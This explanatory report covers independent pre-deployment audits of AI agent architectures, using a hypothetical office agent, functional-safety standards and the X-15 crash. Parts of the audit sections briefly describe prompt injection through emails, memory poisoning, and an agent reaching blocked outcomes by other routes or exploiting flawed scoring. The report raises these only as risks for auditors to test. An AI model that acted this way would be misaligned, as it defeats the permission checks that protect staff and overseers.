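# Independent Audits of AI System Architectures Before Deployment: Proposals, Standards and Scope

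## What an architecture audit is and what its scope has to settle

An architecture audit is an outside examination of how an AI system is built. The architecture includes the system's models, filters, tools, memory and permissions, the links between them, and the process that updates them after release. The auditor examines which parts keep the system safe and whether the developer's records describe the system correctly. If the audit takes place before deployment, the developer can still change the design without disrupting anyone who depends on the system.

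The connections between a system's components matter as much as the components themselves. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) uses the systems theorist Donella Meadows's definition of a system, which requires elements, interconnections and a function or purpose. The paper's subject, the system integration audit, is probably the closest thing in the research literature to an architecture audit. It deals with failures that arise where components meet, which a test of the model alone would miss.

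As a hypothetical example, the staff of a mid-sized company use an AI agent, a language model that can act through software tools as well as write text. The model reads requests and decides what to do. An output filter scans what the model writes and blocks salary figures, passwords and customer records. A permission check between the model and its tools (email, calendar, shared files, the expense system) compares each action with the rights of the employee who asked for it. A long-term memory keeps notes on people, projects and preferences. Once a month, the developer replaces the model with a newer version.

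The filter and the permission check are safety functions, which are parts whose job is to bring a system to a safe state or keep it there. The memory is a form of self-modification, which means any change a system makes to its own weights (the numbers a model learned in training), code, memory or tools. The monthly update is not strictly self-modification because it comes from the developer, but the distinction is less clear if the developer trains each new model on the agent's own past work.

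Now suppose the filter scans emails and chat replies but not calendar invitations. An employee in the personnel department asks the agent to set up a meeting about next year's pay with an outside consultant, and the model pastes the salary table into the invitation. The permission check lets it through because this employee is allowed to see salaries and invite outsiders. Every part works as its designer intended, but the consultant receives the salary table. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls this "safe components, unsafe assembly".

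### Audits, evaluations, certificates and internal reviews

An audit is an independent examination against stated criteria that ends in a reported conclusion. An evaluation is narrower and tests what a model or system does or can do. The glossary in OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) defines an evaluation as one particular test within an assessment, which is a broader judgement that may also draw on documents, interviews and a look at the company's processes. *Audit Cards* (2025) likewise treats an evaluation as a test, run as part of an audit, but its definition of an audit requires only that it be systematic and carried out by an organisation, not that it be independent.

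People use "audit" for different kinds of work on the office agent. An auditor might test the agent's behaviour by sending it 500 trick requests and counting the leaks, or examine its design by reading the filter's code and noticing that calendar invitations bypass the filter. A compliance audit examines the developer's conduct, such as whether it held the security reviews its own policy promises. The agent may pass all 500 tests, and the developer may have held every review, even though the bypass is still there.

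*Audit and Assurance of AI Algorithms* (2021) describes the goal of an audit as raising confidence in a system, with certification as one way to document the result. But an audit can also end in a critical report without a certificate.

Internal review, in which a developer examines its own system, is also often called an audit. *AgentLens* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the pre-deployment audit of agents and assumes that the auditor is typically a maintainer or an in-house security engineer. *Independent Evaluations* (2024), a chapter of a report by the US government agency NTIA, says that self-assessment benefits from access to the relevant material and is often where an independent evaluation starts, but warns that companies may judge themselves more forgivingly than outsiders would. Some companies have an internal audit department with a degree of independence from the product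 teams, but Brundage and colleagues consider this too little independence for credible assurance on its own.

Besides independence, Davis and colleagues take two other requirements from aerospace certification practice. An audit must follow a systematic, traceable process based on a standard, and its evidence must come from the same level as the fault, so an auditor has to test the whole system to rule out a fault of the whole system. They find that many audits equate measures of a model with the performance of a system. Their example is an audit of AI systems for classifying melanoma, which reported figures, such as sensitivity, that described only the model.

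### The parties

Accountants have terms for the roles in an audit, which appear in *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), the international standard for assurance work on subjects other than past financial accounts. The standard comes from the IAASB, the board that writes international auditing standards. The responsible party, here the developer of the office agent, answers for what is being examined. The practitioner is the auditor. The engaging party hires the auditor, and the intended users are the people the auditor expects to use the report.

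For the office agent, the engaging party might be the developer, a hospital considering buying the agent, or the hospital's insurer. The intended users might be the hospital's managers. The nurses whose mail the agent will read also have a stake in the audit, but unless someone names them as users, the auditor may not write anything they can understand or see. If the developer rents the agent's language model from a larger company, that company may be outside the audit contract, and the developer cannot give an auditor access to the model's weights because it does not have them.

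Who pays the auditor is a separate problem. Brundage and colleagues want payment not to depend on the result, but they note that this isn't enough, because an auditor may still suspect that next year's contract or continued access depends on a favorable conclusion this year. They prefer payment models that remove the direct financial tie between the auditor and the audited company, and call for urgent research on what those models could be.

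The division of labour between developer and auditor also affects what the conclusion is about. In what the IAASB calls an attestation engagement, someone other than the auditor measures the subject first and the auditor checks the resulting statement, for example by comparing the developer's diagram of the office agent with the code. In a direct engagement, the auditor does the measuring, which here would mean drawing the diagram independently from the code. This is probably more likely to reveal a connection that nobody at the company remembered.

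### The object, the version and the criteria

An audit can examine a model, a whole system or a company. The system is the natural choice for questions of architecture, since a model has no permission check and a company has many systems. Brundage and colleagues argue for auditing the company, because a developer runs many models and systems, including internal tools with wider permissions than the public product, and a good result for the best-behaved one may mislead people about the rest. They accept that auditing a whole company is hard in practice. A sensible compromise for the office agent might be to audit the system and the few company matters the result depends on, such as who can switch the filter off.

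An audit has to identify the version by more than a product name and a date. OpenAI calls the exact system under test the configuration, and wants reports to identify its model, reasoning setting, tools, safeguards and harness. The harness is the structure of prompts, memory, interfaces and control logic that lets a model carry out a task, and it makes up most of the office agent's architecture. Two customers could run the same model on the same day with different tools and filter settings, so an audit of one installation would be weak evidence about the other.

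Sometimes the auditor needs two versions of a system. SecureBio, an organisation that assesses models for biological risk, tests snapshots as close as possible to the configuration that users will get, and also asks for snapshots without safety filters or safety training. With the office agent, comparing the two would show how much the filter blocks, and so how serious a failure of the filter would be.

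Criteria are the benchmarks against which the auditor judges. They may come from a law, a technical standard or the developer's own policy, and the choice can decide the outcome in advance. If the policy reads "the filter scans all outgoing email", the office agent passes a compliance audit even though the filter does not scan calendar invitations. An adequacy assessment addresses the harder question of whether the rule was good enough. NTIA would have an audit cover both whether controls and performance are as claimed and whether the system has reduced its risks sufficiently. It is hard to find a benchmark for the second. Brundage and colleagues write that no accepted and detailed set of criteria yet exists for the most capable general-purpose systems, so an auditor who judges adequacy has to rely partly on expert opinion, and should disclose where.

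### Access

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) classifies access by how much of a system the auditor can see.

- With black-box access, the auditor can send inputs and study the outputs, and nothing else.
- With grey-box access, the auditor also gets some internal information, for example the probabilities the model assigned to the words it might have written.
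- With white-box access, the auditor can inspect the weights and the activations (the model's internal signals as it handles an input), and can retrain the model to see what it is capable of.

A further category, outside-the-box access, covers source code, documentation, training data, deployment details and the findings of internal tests. Some writers include part of this in white-box access. In *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), white-box access includes source code and the training procedure but typically not the training data, while the glossary of Brundage and colleagues includes the training data as well. Because definitions differ, an audit's scope should list the specific items the auditor can access.

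Black-box access limits what an architecture audit can find. Casper and colleagues note that it hides which subsystems a system contains and prevents an auditor from studying input or output filters separately from the rest. When the office agent declines to send a file, the model, the filter or the permission check might have stopped it, and an auditor cannot tell which from outside. If the model refuses every such request, the permission check could be broken and no one would know until a model update made the agent more likely to comply.

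White-box access to the model doesn't fix this, because the permission check isn't in the weights. The auditor needs something closer to the list that Lv and colleagues assume: source code, configuration files, prompts, tool definitions, connections to outside services, permission settings and guardrails, plus a controlled environment in which to run the agent with its defences on. Running the agent still matters because even thorough documents might describe the system the developer meant to build rather than the one it built. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* argues that black-box access is the bare minimum because it yields concrete evidence about the specific system under audit.

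### Limited and reasonable assurance

The assurance level is how much confidence the audit's conclusion should give its users. The IAASB defines two levels by engagement risk, which is the risk that the auditor reaches an inappropriate conclusion when the information under examination is materially wrong. For reasonable assurance, the stronger level, the auditor works until that risk is acceptably low. For limited assurance, the auditor does less work and accepts a higher risk, but the work must still raise users' confidence by more than a trivial amount.

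FRAS Canada's *What is the difference between reasonable and limited assurance?* explains that a reasonable-assurance report contains a positive conclusion and a limited-assurance report a negative one. For the office agent, the positive conclusion would read roughly, "In our opinion, the permission check meets the stated criteria in all material respects." The negative one would read, "Nothing has come to our attention that causes us to believe it does not." A hurried reader could confuse the two, but the positive conclusion requires far more evidence. An auditor who spent three days on the code and one who spent three months could both honestly sign the negative conclusion, but only the second should sign the positive one.

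Neither level of assurance is a guarantee. ICAEW, a professional body for chartered accountants, says absolute assurance does not exist because the risk never falls to zero. If an auditor cannot reach even the agreed level, and a qualified conclusion would not serve the users, the IAASB requires the auditor to disclaim a conclusion or, where the law allows, withdraw.

Assurance is also distinct from safety. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels for frontier developers, and they point out that an auditor could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are very poor.

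### Exclusions and the end of validity

Every audit leaves things out, and its report should list them. *Best Practice* (2026), guidance for outside evaluators from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of governments, has a similar rule for single tests. It says evaluators should define precisely, in advance, what a test measures and acknowledge what it leaves out. That definition limits the claims the result can support. An audit of the office agent might exclude the company's mail server, the rented model's training data and any tool that a customer adds later.

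Drawing that line is harder for agents than for most software. Lv and colleagues observe that an agent's risks come from interactions among prompts, tools, files and defences, and that its security boundary is not well defined. An auditor may therefore discover partway through that the agreed scope left out the dangerous part. For this reason, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be free to adjust the scope during the audit. They also warn that a narrow scope lets a company meet its commitments in form but not in substance. A developer will reasonably want some limit on what the auditor can examine, so the contract should settle who decides when the two disagree.

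An audit's scope also has to define when its conclusion stops being true, because a new model, a relaxed filter threshold or one extra tool can change the risk. Brundage and colleagues propose that each certificate list the conditions it rests on and the changes that would require a new review. They concede that the field doesn't agree on how large a change has to be before it counts.

The office agent's model changes monthly and its memory changes daily, so a conclusion about the exact system tested would be out of date almost immediately. The developer could pay for an audit every month. Alternatively, the auditor could examine the update process against a pre-approved change plan, which sets out the changes the developer may make later and how it will test each one. A conclusion about the process would last longer, but it would rely on tests the auditor would not observe.

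### What the auditor could ask about the office agent

Once the scope is fixed, an architecture audit might verify that the safety functions exist and work, that learning or self-modification stays within bounds, and that the technical documentation (the developer's records of design, data, training, testing and known limits) matches the system. Checking that a safety function exists is separate from checking that it works, because a filter can be present in the code but switched off in the product. The auditor can check the bounds only if someone has written them down. The auditor also uses the documentation to plan the rest of the audit, so a tool missing from it goes untested.

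| Part | Safety functions | Bounds on change | Documentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | Does it refuse to reveal a colleague's salary, even when the instruction sits inside an email it is reading? | Can anything besides the monthly update alter its weights or standing instructions? | Is the model in use the one that the records name? |
| Output filter | Does all outgoing text pass through it, invitations and file names included? If it crashes, does the text stop or go out? | Who can change the blocking threshold, and does a test follow? | Do the blocked categories in the records match the rules in the code? |
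| Permission check | Does it apply the employee's rights, or the agent's own wider ones? Can the model reach a tool by another route? | Can the agent give itself a new tool or permission? | Do the records list every tool the agent can call? |
| Long-term memory | Does it keep one employee's notes out of another's answers? | Can text from a stranger's email become a lasting note that steers later actions? | Do the records show what it keeps and for how long? |
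| Monthly update | Can the developer go back to last month's model if the new one misbehaves? | Which tests must a new model pass, and who can waive them? | Does the change log account for every difference between versions? |

The table covers each part separately, so it leaves out the connections. Davis and colleagues sort these by where they occur. Some are between components of one system. For example, a manager asks the agent about a planned redundancy, and the agent saves a note. A week later, a junior employee asks what the manager is working on, and the agent reveals the plan from memory. The permission check doesn't prevent this because it applies only to tool calls. Other connections are between the system and its surroundings. If the permission check asks employees to confirm unusual actions, and they learn to click "yes" without reading, it gives little protection. Still others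 are between AI systems, as when the office agent takes instructions from an email that another company's agent wrote. To examine any of these connections, the auditor has to run the parts together, with real permissions and a memory that already contains information.

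## Safety functions in machine-safety standards, 1998 to 2026

Engineers were checking whether safety functions exist and work long before anyone built an AI agent. Their main standard is IEC 61508, which the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) first published in 1998. It covers safety systems with electrical, electronic or programmable parts. The current text is the second edition, *Functional safety of electrical / electronic / programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2010). The machinery, rail, nuclear and process industries have based their own standards on IEC 61508.

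The standard came out of an argument about whether to trust software in safety systems. *Functional Safety* (Lundteigen, 2026), a textbook chapter from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, describes how plants before the 1980s built their safety logic from electromechanical relays. When programmable controllers arrived, many safety engineers distrusted them because software was harder to follow than wiring, its faults could stay hidden until a rare condition triggered them, and later changes could introduce new ones. Much the same objections apply to trained models today. For conventional software, industry responded by giving the safety system a narrow task with a stated reliability and demanding evidence for both.

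### From hazards to safety functions

Work under IEC 61508 begins with the equipment under control, which may be a machine, a vehicle or a whole plant, considered without its safety systems. Engineers define its boundary and look for hazards, often in a HAZOP (hazard and operability study), a workshop where people who design, run and maintain the equipment discuss how it could deviate from normal operation and what would happen if it did.

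Engineers can add a safety function if the normal controls leave too much risk. In an overview of the standard, IEC (2022) distinguishes the hazard analysis, which determines what the function must do, from the risk assessment, which determines how reliably it must do it. The overview's example, a pressure vessel that might burst, specifies both precisely enough to test. A valve must open within two seconds once the pressure reaches 2.6 bar, and the function must reduce the risk by a factor of 150, which means it may fail no more than once in 150 demands.

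IEC 61508 prescribes this method but, as Omron's *How Do The Requirements Of IEC 61508 Change* points out, does not stipulate which safety functions an application needs or how reliable they must be. A hazard missing from the analysis therefore gets no safety function. Control systems often fail this way. A study by Britain's Health and Safety Executive, reproduced in IEC's overview, traced 44% of 34 incidents to the specification and another 20% to changes after commissioning.

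The office agent's calendar gap is a specification failure, because nobody wrote down that salary figures can also leave in a calendar invitation. A leaked salary table falls outside IEC 61508, which defines harm as injury or damage to health, property or the environment, but the standard's procedure is easy to adapt. The hazard is that salary figures reach an outsider, the safety function blocks any outgoing text that contains them, and the risk assessment sets a numerical limit on how often the function may fail.

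### Safety integrity levels

The required reliability of a safety function is expressed as a safety integrity level (SIL) from 1 to 4. The SIL is based on the average probability that the function fails when needed if it acts less than once a year on average, and on the rate of dangerous failures per hour if it acts more often or continuously.

| Level | Failures per demand, if rarely needed | Dangerous failures per hour, if often needed | Minimum independence of the assessor |
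|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 | Independent person |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million | Independent person or department |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million | Independent department or organisation |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 billion to 1 in 100 million | Independent organisation |

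Each safety function has its own safety integrity level (SIL), so one system may contain functions at several levels. Lundteigen adds that some industries exclude SIL 4 because they consider it unrealistic to build and operate a function at that level, while railway signalling relies on it.

The choice of scale makes a large difference. Suppose the office agent's model generates ten messages a week that would disclose salary figures to outsiders, and the filter misses 1% of them. A 1% failure rate per demand lies on the boundary between SIL 1 and SIL 2. But the filter acts far more than once a year, so the hourly scale applies. The filter would miss about five messages a year, or 0.0006 per hour, which is about 60 times the limit for SIL 1.

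Each integrity level determines how carefully engineers must work, as well as the allowed probability of failure. Hardware wears out at random, at rates engineers can measure, but a design mistake causes the same failure whenever the same conditions recur. According to IEC's overview, integrity levels exist because these systematic failures are important. The standard's tables mark techniques as mandatory, highly recommended, recommended or not recommended. For example, developers must document each step at every level, but static analysis of error-prone parts of a programming language becomes "highly recommended" only at SIL 3.

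### The assessment and the assessor

An independent functional safety assessment checks whether the project has met the standard's requirements. Lundteigen describes how assessors spot-check the main documents, such as the safety plan, the hazard study and the requirements specification, and hold interviews or a workshop. One or two people typically prepare for a few days, then spend a day or two on the visit.

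Assessors work from a checklist. Two of the questions in Lundteigen's example are whether the outputs stay in a safe state until someone resets the system, and whether the program shuts the system down if a fault outlasts the permitted repair time. The software template from the 61508 Association (2023) lists each item with the relevant clauses, the supporting documents and the assessor's comments. The assessment ends in a report that lists the findings and who must deal with them.

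A few days can be enough to assess a complicated installation because many of the components arrive with their own certificates and the standard pushes designers towards simple logic. The office agent's assessor would probably have neither advantage. In the process industry, an assessment is mandatory before start-up and then at regular intervals, for example every five years, but the office agent's developer would replace the model 60 times in that period.

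How independent the assessor must be depends on the SIL. For SIL 1, one person who did not do the work under review is enough, but SIL 4 requires an independent organisation. For SIL 2 and SIL 3, the standard's table, reproduced in Yokogawa's *Functional Safety Assessments*, gives two options, one stricter than the other, and the choice depends on the circumstances. Commercial assessors such as Intertek (2026) offer to act as the independent organisation for SIL 3 and above.

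Omron, using extracts from the IEC's FAQ, explains that a company's internal body can qualify as an independent organisation if its management and resources are separate from those of the developers. A small firm may have to hire outsiders even where the standard requires only an independent person. Accepting internal bodies is more permissive than the view Brundage and colleagues take of internal audit.

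### How many trials a claim needs

Suppose the office agent's developer claims that the filter misses fewer than 1% of the messages it should block. An auditor can send such messages and count the misses. If the true miss rate were p, the chance that n independent trials would all succeed is (1 − p)^n. The auditor chooses n so that this chance is no more than 5%:

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

For p = 1%, the formula gives 298.1, so the auditor needs 299 trials without a miss. For p = 0.1%, the auditor needs 2,995. The 95% confidence describes the test procedure, since a filter with a miss rate of p or worse would pass at most one such test in 20. If the auditor wants to allow for a single miss, the 1% claim requires 473 trials.

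Part 7 of the standard contains a rounded version of this calculation for software with an operating history. IEC (2000) requires 300 failure-free demands for SIL 1, 3,000 for SIL 2, 30,000 for SIL 3 and 300,000 for SIL 4, all at 95% confidence. On the hourly scale, SIL 3 requires 300 million hours without a failure, or about 34,000 years for one installation. Operators may combine hours from several sites only if the software version is identical, the inputs are similar and there is an effective system for reporting failures. For the filter that receives ten dangerous messages a week, even the SIL 1 limit would require about 17,800 trials without a failure.

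These figures are valid only if the test inputs have the same distribution as the inputs in real use, the trials are independent, and someone notices every failure. The first condition could fail in the earlier example of 500 trick requests. If the agent leaks nothing in 500 trials, the formula puts the leak rate below 0.6%. But if none of the requests involved a calendar invitation, and 2% of sensitive messages in real use travel in invitations, the filter misses at least 2% of those messages.

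The trials may also not be independent. An auditor who sends one request 500 times with different names learns much less than the formula implies. A deliberate attacker is a harder case, because he looks for messages that get through, and no fixed distribution describes what he will send. The monthly update also weakens old results, because a new model could phrase things differently even if the filter stays the same, so last month's trials may no longer resemble what the filter receives.

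### Two safeguards with a shared weakness

A developer whose filter misses 1% of dangerous messages might add a second safeguard that also misses 1%. If the two fail independently, 1% of 1% of dangerous messages, or 0.01%, get past both.

If a tenth of each safeguard's failures have a cause that defeats both, the shared causes alone make both fail 0.1% of the time. The other failures, 0.9% for each safeguard, coincide by chance about 0.008% of the time (0.009 × 0.009). Both safeguards therefore fail together about 0.11% of the time, 11 times as often as independent safeguards would. Nearly all of these joint failures come from the shared causes, so fixing faults that affect only one safeguard would hardly reduce them.

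Engineers call these common-cause failures. The IEC's examples include inadequate air conditioning in a room that houses redundant systems, fire, flooding, earthquakes and poor maintenance. Using different software in each channel doesn't remove the problem, because all of it may follow the same faulty specification. The office agent's filter and permission check seem different, but both might rely on a label that marks a file as confidential. If someone in the personnel department forgot to add the label, both would fail. A second language model that checks the first one's output may have been trained on similar data and be vulnerable to the same tricks.

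IEC 61508 gives modest credit for redundancy. According to the chip maker Microchip, two sufficiently independent elements that are each suitable for one level may together count for the next level up, but a designer may take this step only once. The rule concerns the quality of the design process, not a measured failure rate. Still, one level corresponds to a factor of ten, which is close to the ninefold improvement in the example with shared causes and well below the hundredfold improvement that full independence would have given.

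The one-tenth figure is an assumption, and an auditor should ask where any such figure comes from. Part 6 of the standard, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2010), contains a method for estimating it for hardware. For two learned safeguards, the auditor would probably have to run both on the same inputs and count the joint failures. Showing directly that they fail together less than 0.01% of the time would take about 30,000 trials with no joint failure, so developers are strongly tempted to test each safeguard separately and multiply the failure rates.

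### AI techniques in the 2010 edition

A table of software design techniques in Part 3 of IEC 61508 lists "Artificial intelligence – fault correction" as not recommended for SIL 2 and above. *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act* (2022) gives the reasons from a companion table. AI may make it harder to show that the software meets its safety specification and has no built-in design faults. It may also make the design harder to understand, predict and test.

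Writers disagree about how much this row rules out. Lundteigen reads the 2010 edition as not permitting AI at all. *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act* treats the row as a warning about AI in general, and reports that the rail, process and machinery standards are equally strict. But the row concerns a narrower technique. *AI at work* (2021) notes that part 7 mentions AI as an efficient way to predict and correct faults, and that the standard takes no account of learning systems. Lundteigen also explains in the same chapter that engineers may use a technique that is "not recommended" if they can justify it. The general ban is therefore an interpretation of a text that seems to discourage one use of AI and leave the others unaddressed.

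The ban still has strong technical reasons behind it. Lundteigen points out that the specification of a trained system is implicit in its training data, and that engineers can't review its code as they would conventional software. An assessor therefore has little basis for comparing the design with the requirements.

*On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence* (2020) argues that an AI component can still have a safety integrity level (SIL). The hazard analysis treats any control system as a black box, so engineers can set the level by the usual methods, and only the rules for showing that the component reaches it may have to differ. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022), from the German ExamAI project, argues that simple rules for determining a SIL and choosing measures to match can hardly work for machine learning. It proposes that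 developers instead argue in each case why their chosen measures are sufficient. The two papers disagree less than they seem to, because a developer could take a target failure rate from the hazard analysis and then use a case-specific argument to show that the system meets it.

### ISO/IEC TR 5469 and its successor

In January 2024 the IEC and the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report with guidance on learned components. The Bureau of Indian Standards adopted it without changes as *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). The report sorts AI components by technology class and usage level. The class describes how far engineers can show that a component has the properties safety requires.

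- In Class I, the existing safety standards are sufficient.
- In Class II, they are not, but additional methods can make up the difference.
- In Class III, no known methods reduce the risk enough.

One system can contain components of more than one class. The software libraries that run a neural network may be Class I, while the trained network is more likely to be Class II or III. The usage level describes what the component does, as in these examples from the office agent.

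| Usage level | Role of the AI component | Possible example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Works inside the safety system, where it can make automatic decisions | A trained filter that blocks messages |
| A2 | Works inside the safety system but makes no automatic decisions | A model that warns staff when the filter behaves oddly |
| B1 | Helps to develop a safety function that can decide automatically | A coding tool that writes the permission check |
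| B2 | Helps to develop a safety function that cannot decide automatically | A coding tool that writes a fault display |
| C | Works outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly | A language model that changes how often the permission check must step in |
| D | Works outside the safety function and cannot affect it | A language model fully isolated from the permission check |

For Class III components, the scheme offers no solution at levels A1 to C. At level D, the ordinary safety standards apply whatever the class. A developer that cannot explain its language model therefore has a good reason to aim for level D, and an auditor has to verify that the system qualifies. The model is not fully separated from the permission check if it can edit the check's settings or slow the check down with a flood of requests.

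Components at usage levels A1 to C may learn only during development, while those at level D may continue to learn in use. A filter that adjusted itself whenever users complained about a blocked message would not be acceptable. The agent's long-term memory, if it counts as learning, would have to stay outside every safety function.

A trained model is hard to test even if it doesn't learn in use. It has no written specification, and TR 5469 notes that the measures against different risks can interfere with one another. If the developer retrains the filter on more examples of passwords, it may become worse at recognising salary figures, so the assessor has to test everything again. The report suggests making rare events with severe effects more frequent in the test data. This is sensible, but the auditor can then no longer read the ordinary failure rate directly from the results.

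Because of these difficulties, TR 5469 favours a robust architecture over improving the quality of the AI alone. It describes three main designs, which developers can combine. In the first, a monitor switches to a simpler back-up without AI, or turns the power off, when it detects danger. In the second, a supervision function, sometimes called a safety cage, keeps the component's outputs within safe limits. In the third, several models do the same task and vote. Voting works best if the models differ, for instance because separate teams trained them on different data. If the monitor itself uses AI, the developer has to justify its independence from the component it watches, because a shared cause could make both fail.

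If the cage's limits are too simple, they restrict the learned component so much that it behaves like the limiter, which makes it pointless to use. The monitor may also intervene too late for a moving machine to stop safely.

*Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems* (Ladkin, 2024), a commentary on TR 5469, still describes the verification of machine-learning subsystems in safety-critical applications as an open question. According to TR 5469, the AI row in IEC 61508 is under review for a future edition.

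Its successor is ISO/IEC TS 22440, a three-part technical specification covering requirements, guidance and examples. Unlike the report, it would set requirements that auditors could check against. The first part, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 1*, entered the work programme in May 2024. The comment period on the committee draft of the examples, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, closed on April 11, 2026. In July 2026 Lundteigen described the work as unfinished, and the British standards catalogue lists the original report, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence. Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), as current. Meanwhile, some industries are moving cautiously. For example, iTeh Standards' *Railway Applications* describes a draft amendment to the European rail software standard that accepts AI mainly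 in software that is not safety-critical and as an aid to developers.

### UL 4600 and the safety case

UL 4600 requires a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The ExamAI project favoured the same approach. Safety cases come from British regulation of hazardous industries. After an explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people in 1988, Lord Cullen's public inquiry recommended that operators of offshore installations submit a safety case to the regulator, and 1992 regulations made this compulsory. Each operator then had to explain why its own installation was safe, whereas earlier rules had mostly prescribed particular equipment and procedures.

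UL 4600, from the American safety organisation UL, covers self-driving vehicles and other products that operate without human supervision. It lists topics that the safety case must address, including risk analysis, testing, data integrity and the product's interaction with people. But UL states that the standard sets no performance criteria or pass mark. The developer must keep a log of hazards, and according to UL's summary of the scope, any reasonable way of compiling it can be acceptable.

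ANSI/UL 4600 requires an independent assessor, who may be an employee of the developer. *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*, by one of the standard's principal contributors, explains that this person mainly audits whether the safety case is complete and traceable. Experts within the development team carry out the substantive technical assessment. Colleagues of the people who wrote the safety argument therefore make the hardest judgement, which is whether the argument is right.

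A safety case for the office agent might claim that no salary figure reaches an outsider. The developer supports this by saying that the filter scans every outgoing channel, citing a list of channels as evidence. If the developer generated the list from the code, it would include calendar invitations, and someone would notice that the filter does not scan them. An engineer writing the list from memory could omit them. The argument would then be wrong, but an assessor who checked only that it looked complete and that every claim could be traced to a document might accept it.

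Outsiders may never learn the result of an assessment. Philip Koopman, a main author of UL 4600, encourages companies to use an external assessor, but companies that conform to the standard receive no special certification and need not announce that they conform. Koopman told Mobility Engineering that "the only people that know about it are the people in the room" (*Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard*). A hospital that wanted to buy the office agent would have to ask for the assessment in its contract.

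The third edition of UL 4600 added autonomous trucks (UL Standards & Engagement, *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600*, 2023). Engineers still use the standard. *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* (2026) combines it with ISO 5083, a newer standard for the design and testing of automated driving systems.

### Systems without a complete hazard list

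All of these standards depend on someone identifying the hazards, and nobody can write a complete list for a general-purpose language model. The office agent's users can ask it for almost anything, and each new tool adds more possibilities. TR 5469 recognises that a vague specification makes even the tolerable level of safety hard to define, because the meaning of "safety function" depends on the specification.

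One reply is that an auditor can assess a simple safeguard outside the model. The valve on the pressure vessel opens at 2.6 bar whatever made the pressure rise. Similarly, the permission check stops the model from deleting a shared folder unless the employee who made the request has the right to delete it, whatever led the model to try. The agent has a fixed set of tools, each with a limited number of actions, so an auditor can list every action, read the code that allows or refuses it, and test that code. The permission check is conventional software, so the methods of IEC 61508 suit it well.

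This works for hazards that are recognisable actions, such as a payment above a limit or an email to an outside address. It works much less well when the harm depends on what a text means. Suppose the agent writes to the consultant that a colleague's pay "will match what Tom got last spring". The message contains no figure, but the consultant may know what Tom got. To catch this, the filter would have to understand language and context about as well as the model does. It would then be a learned component at usage level A1, with no complete specification of its own. TR 5469 accepts that a supervisory function is sometimes not feasible, for example when decisions are highly complex. An auditor of the office agent could reasonably give a firm conclusion about which tools the model can use and a much weaker one about what it writes.

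Even a simple safeguard on an AI system needs tougher tests than a pressure vessel's valve, because the system may find a way around it. TR 5469 warns that learning systems can exploit flaws in the way developers score them, and that attackers can craft inputs that mislead a model. The auditor of the permission check should therefore look for other routes to the same result. For example, a model that lacks permission to email a file might be able to put it in a shared folder that outsiders can open.

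The reply also depends on the system having a safe state. For the pressure vessel, this is an open valve. For an agent in an ordinary office, refusing to act is usually safe enough. But in a hospital, the filter might misclassify a patient's allergy warning as a confidential record and block it. The hazard analysis for that installation would have to include the harm the filter can cause even when it works as designed.

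## Stability of systems that learn or rewrite themselves, 1967 to 2025

Under TR 5469, safety functions cannot use components that keep learning while in use. NASA took the opposite approach in the 1960s, when it flew a rocket plane whose control system retuned itself throughout each flight.

### The X-15 crash

The X-15 was an experimental aircraft that made 199 flights between 1959 and 1968 and reached 6.7 times the speed of sound. In a flight of about 12 minutes, it could climb from thick air to near-vacuum and back. Its tail surfaces had a strong effect in thick air and almost none at the top of the climb, so the controller had to move them much harder at high altitude than at low altitude. Engineers call the strength of the controller's response the gain. Hovakimyan, in lecture slides on the history of adaptive control, describes the same problem in autopilots of the early 1950s, where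 no fixed gain suited every altitude and speed.

One of the three X-15 aircraft carried Honeywell's MH-96, a controller that set its own gain. According to NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971), the MH-96 raised the gain until the system began to oscillate slightly, a sign of approaching instability, and lowered it when the oscillation passed a preset level. Its designers did not need accurate aerodynamic data in advance, and NASA considered the aircraft better than the other two for flights out of the atmosphere.

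The method depended on detecting that oscillation. On two flights the pilot's commands saturated the electronics and masked it, so the gain rose past the point of stability. The same tail surfaces controlled both pitch and roll, and the pitch commands used up all their movement, so the pilot briefly could not control roll.

Barshi, Statler and Orr reconstruct the aircraft's 65th flight, flown by Major Michael Adams on November 15, 1967, in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*. One minute after launch, the motor of an experiment on the right wingtip began arcing, which disturbed the electrical system for nearly three minutes. Malfunction lights came on and the nose drifted to the right, while ground control told Adams that he was looking "real good". At 10:34:01 he reported a spin. He recovered from it half a minute later, upside down and diving. Within seven seconds the MH-96 was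 driving the control surfaces back and forth to their limits as fast as they could move. The aircraft began to break up 17 seconds after that, and Adams was killed. Dennehy, Orr and colleagues (2014), in *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident*, describe it as the only aerospace accident to kill the crew of a vehicle with adaptive flight control.

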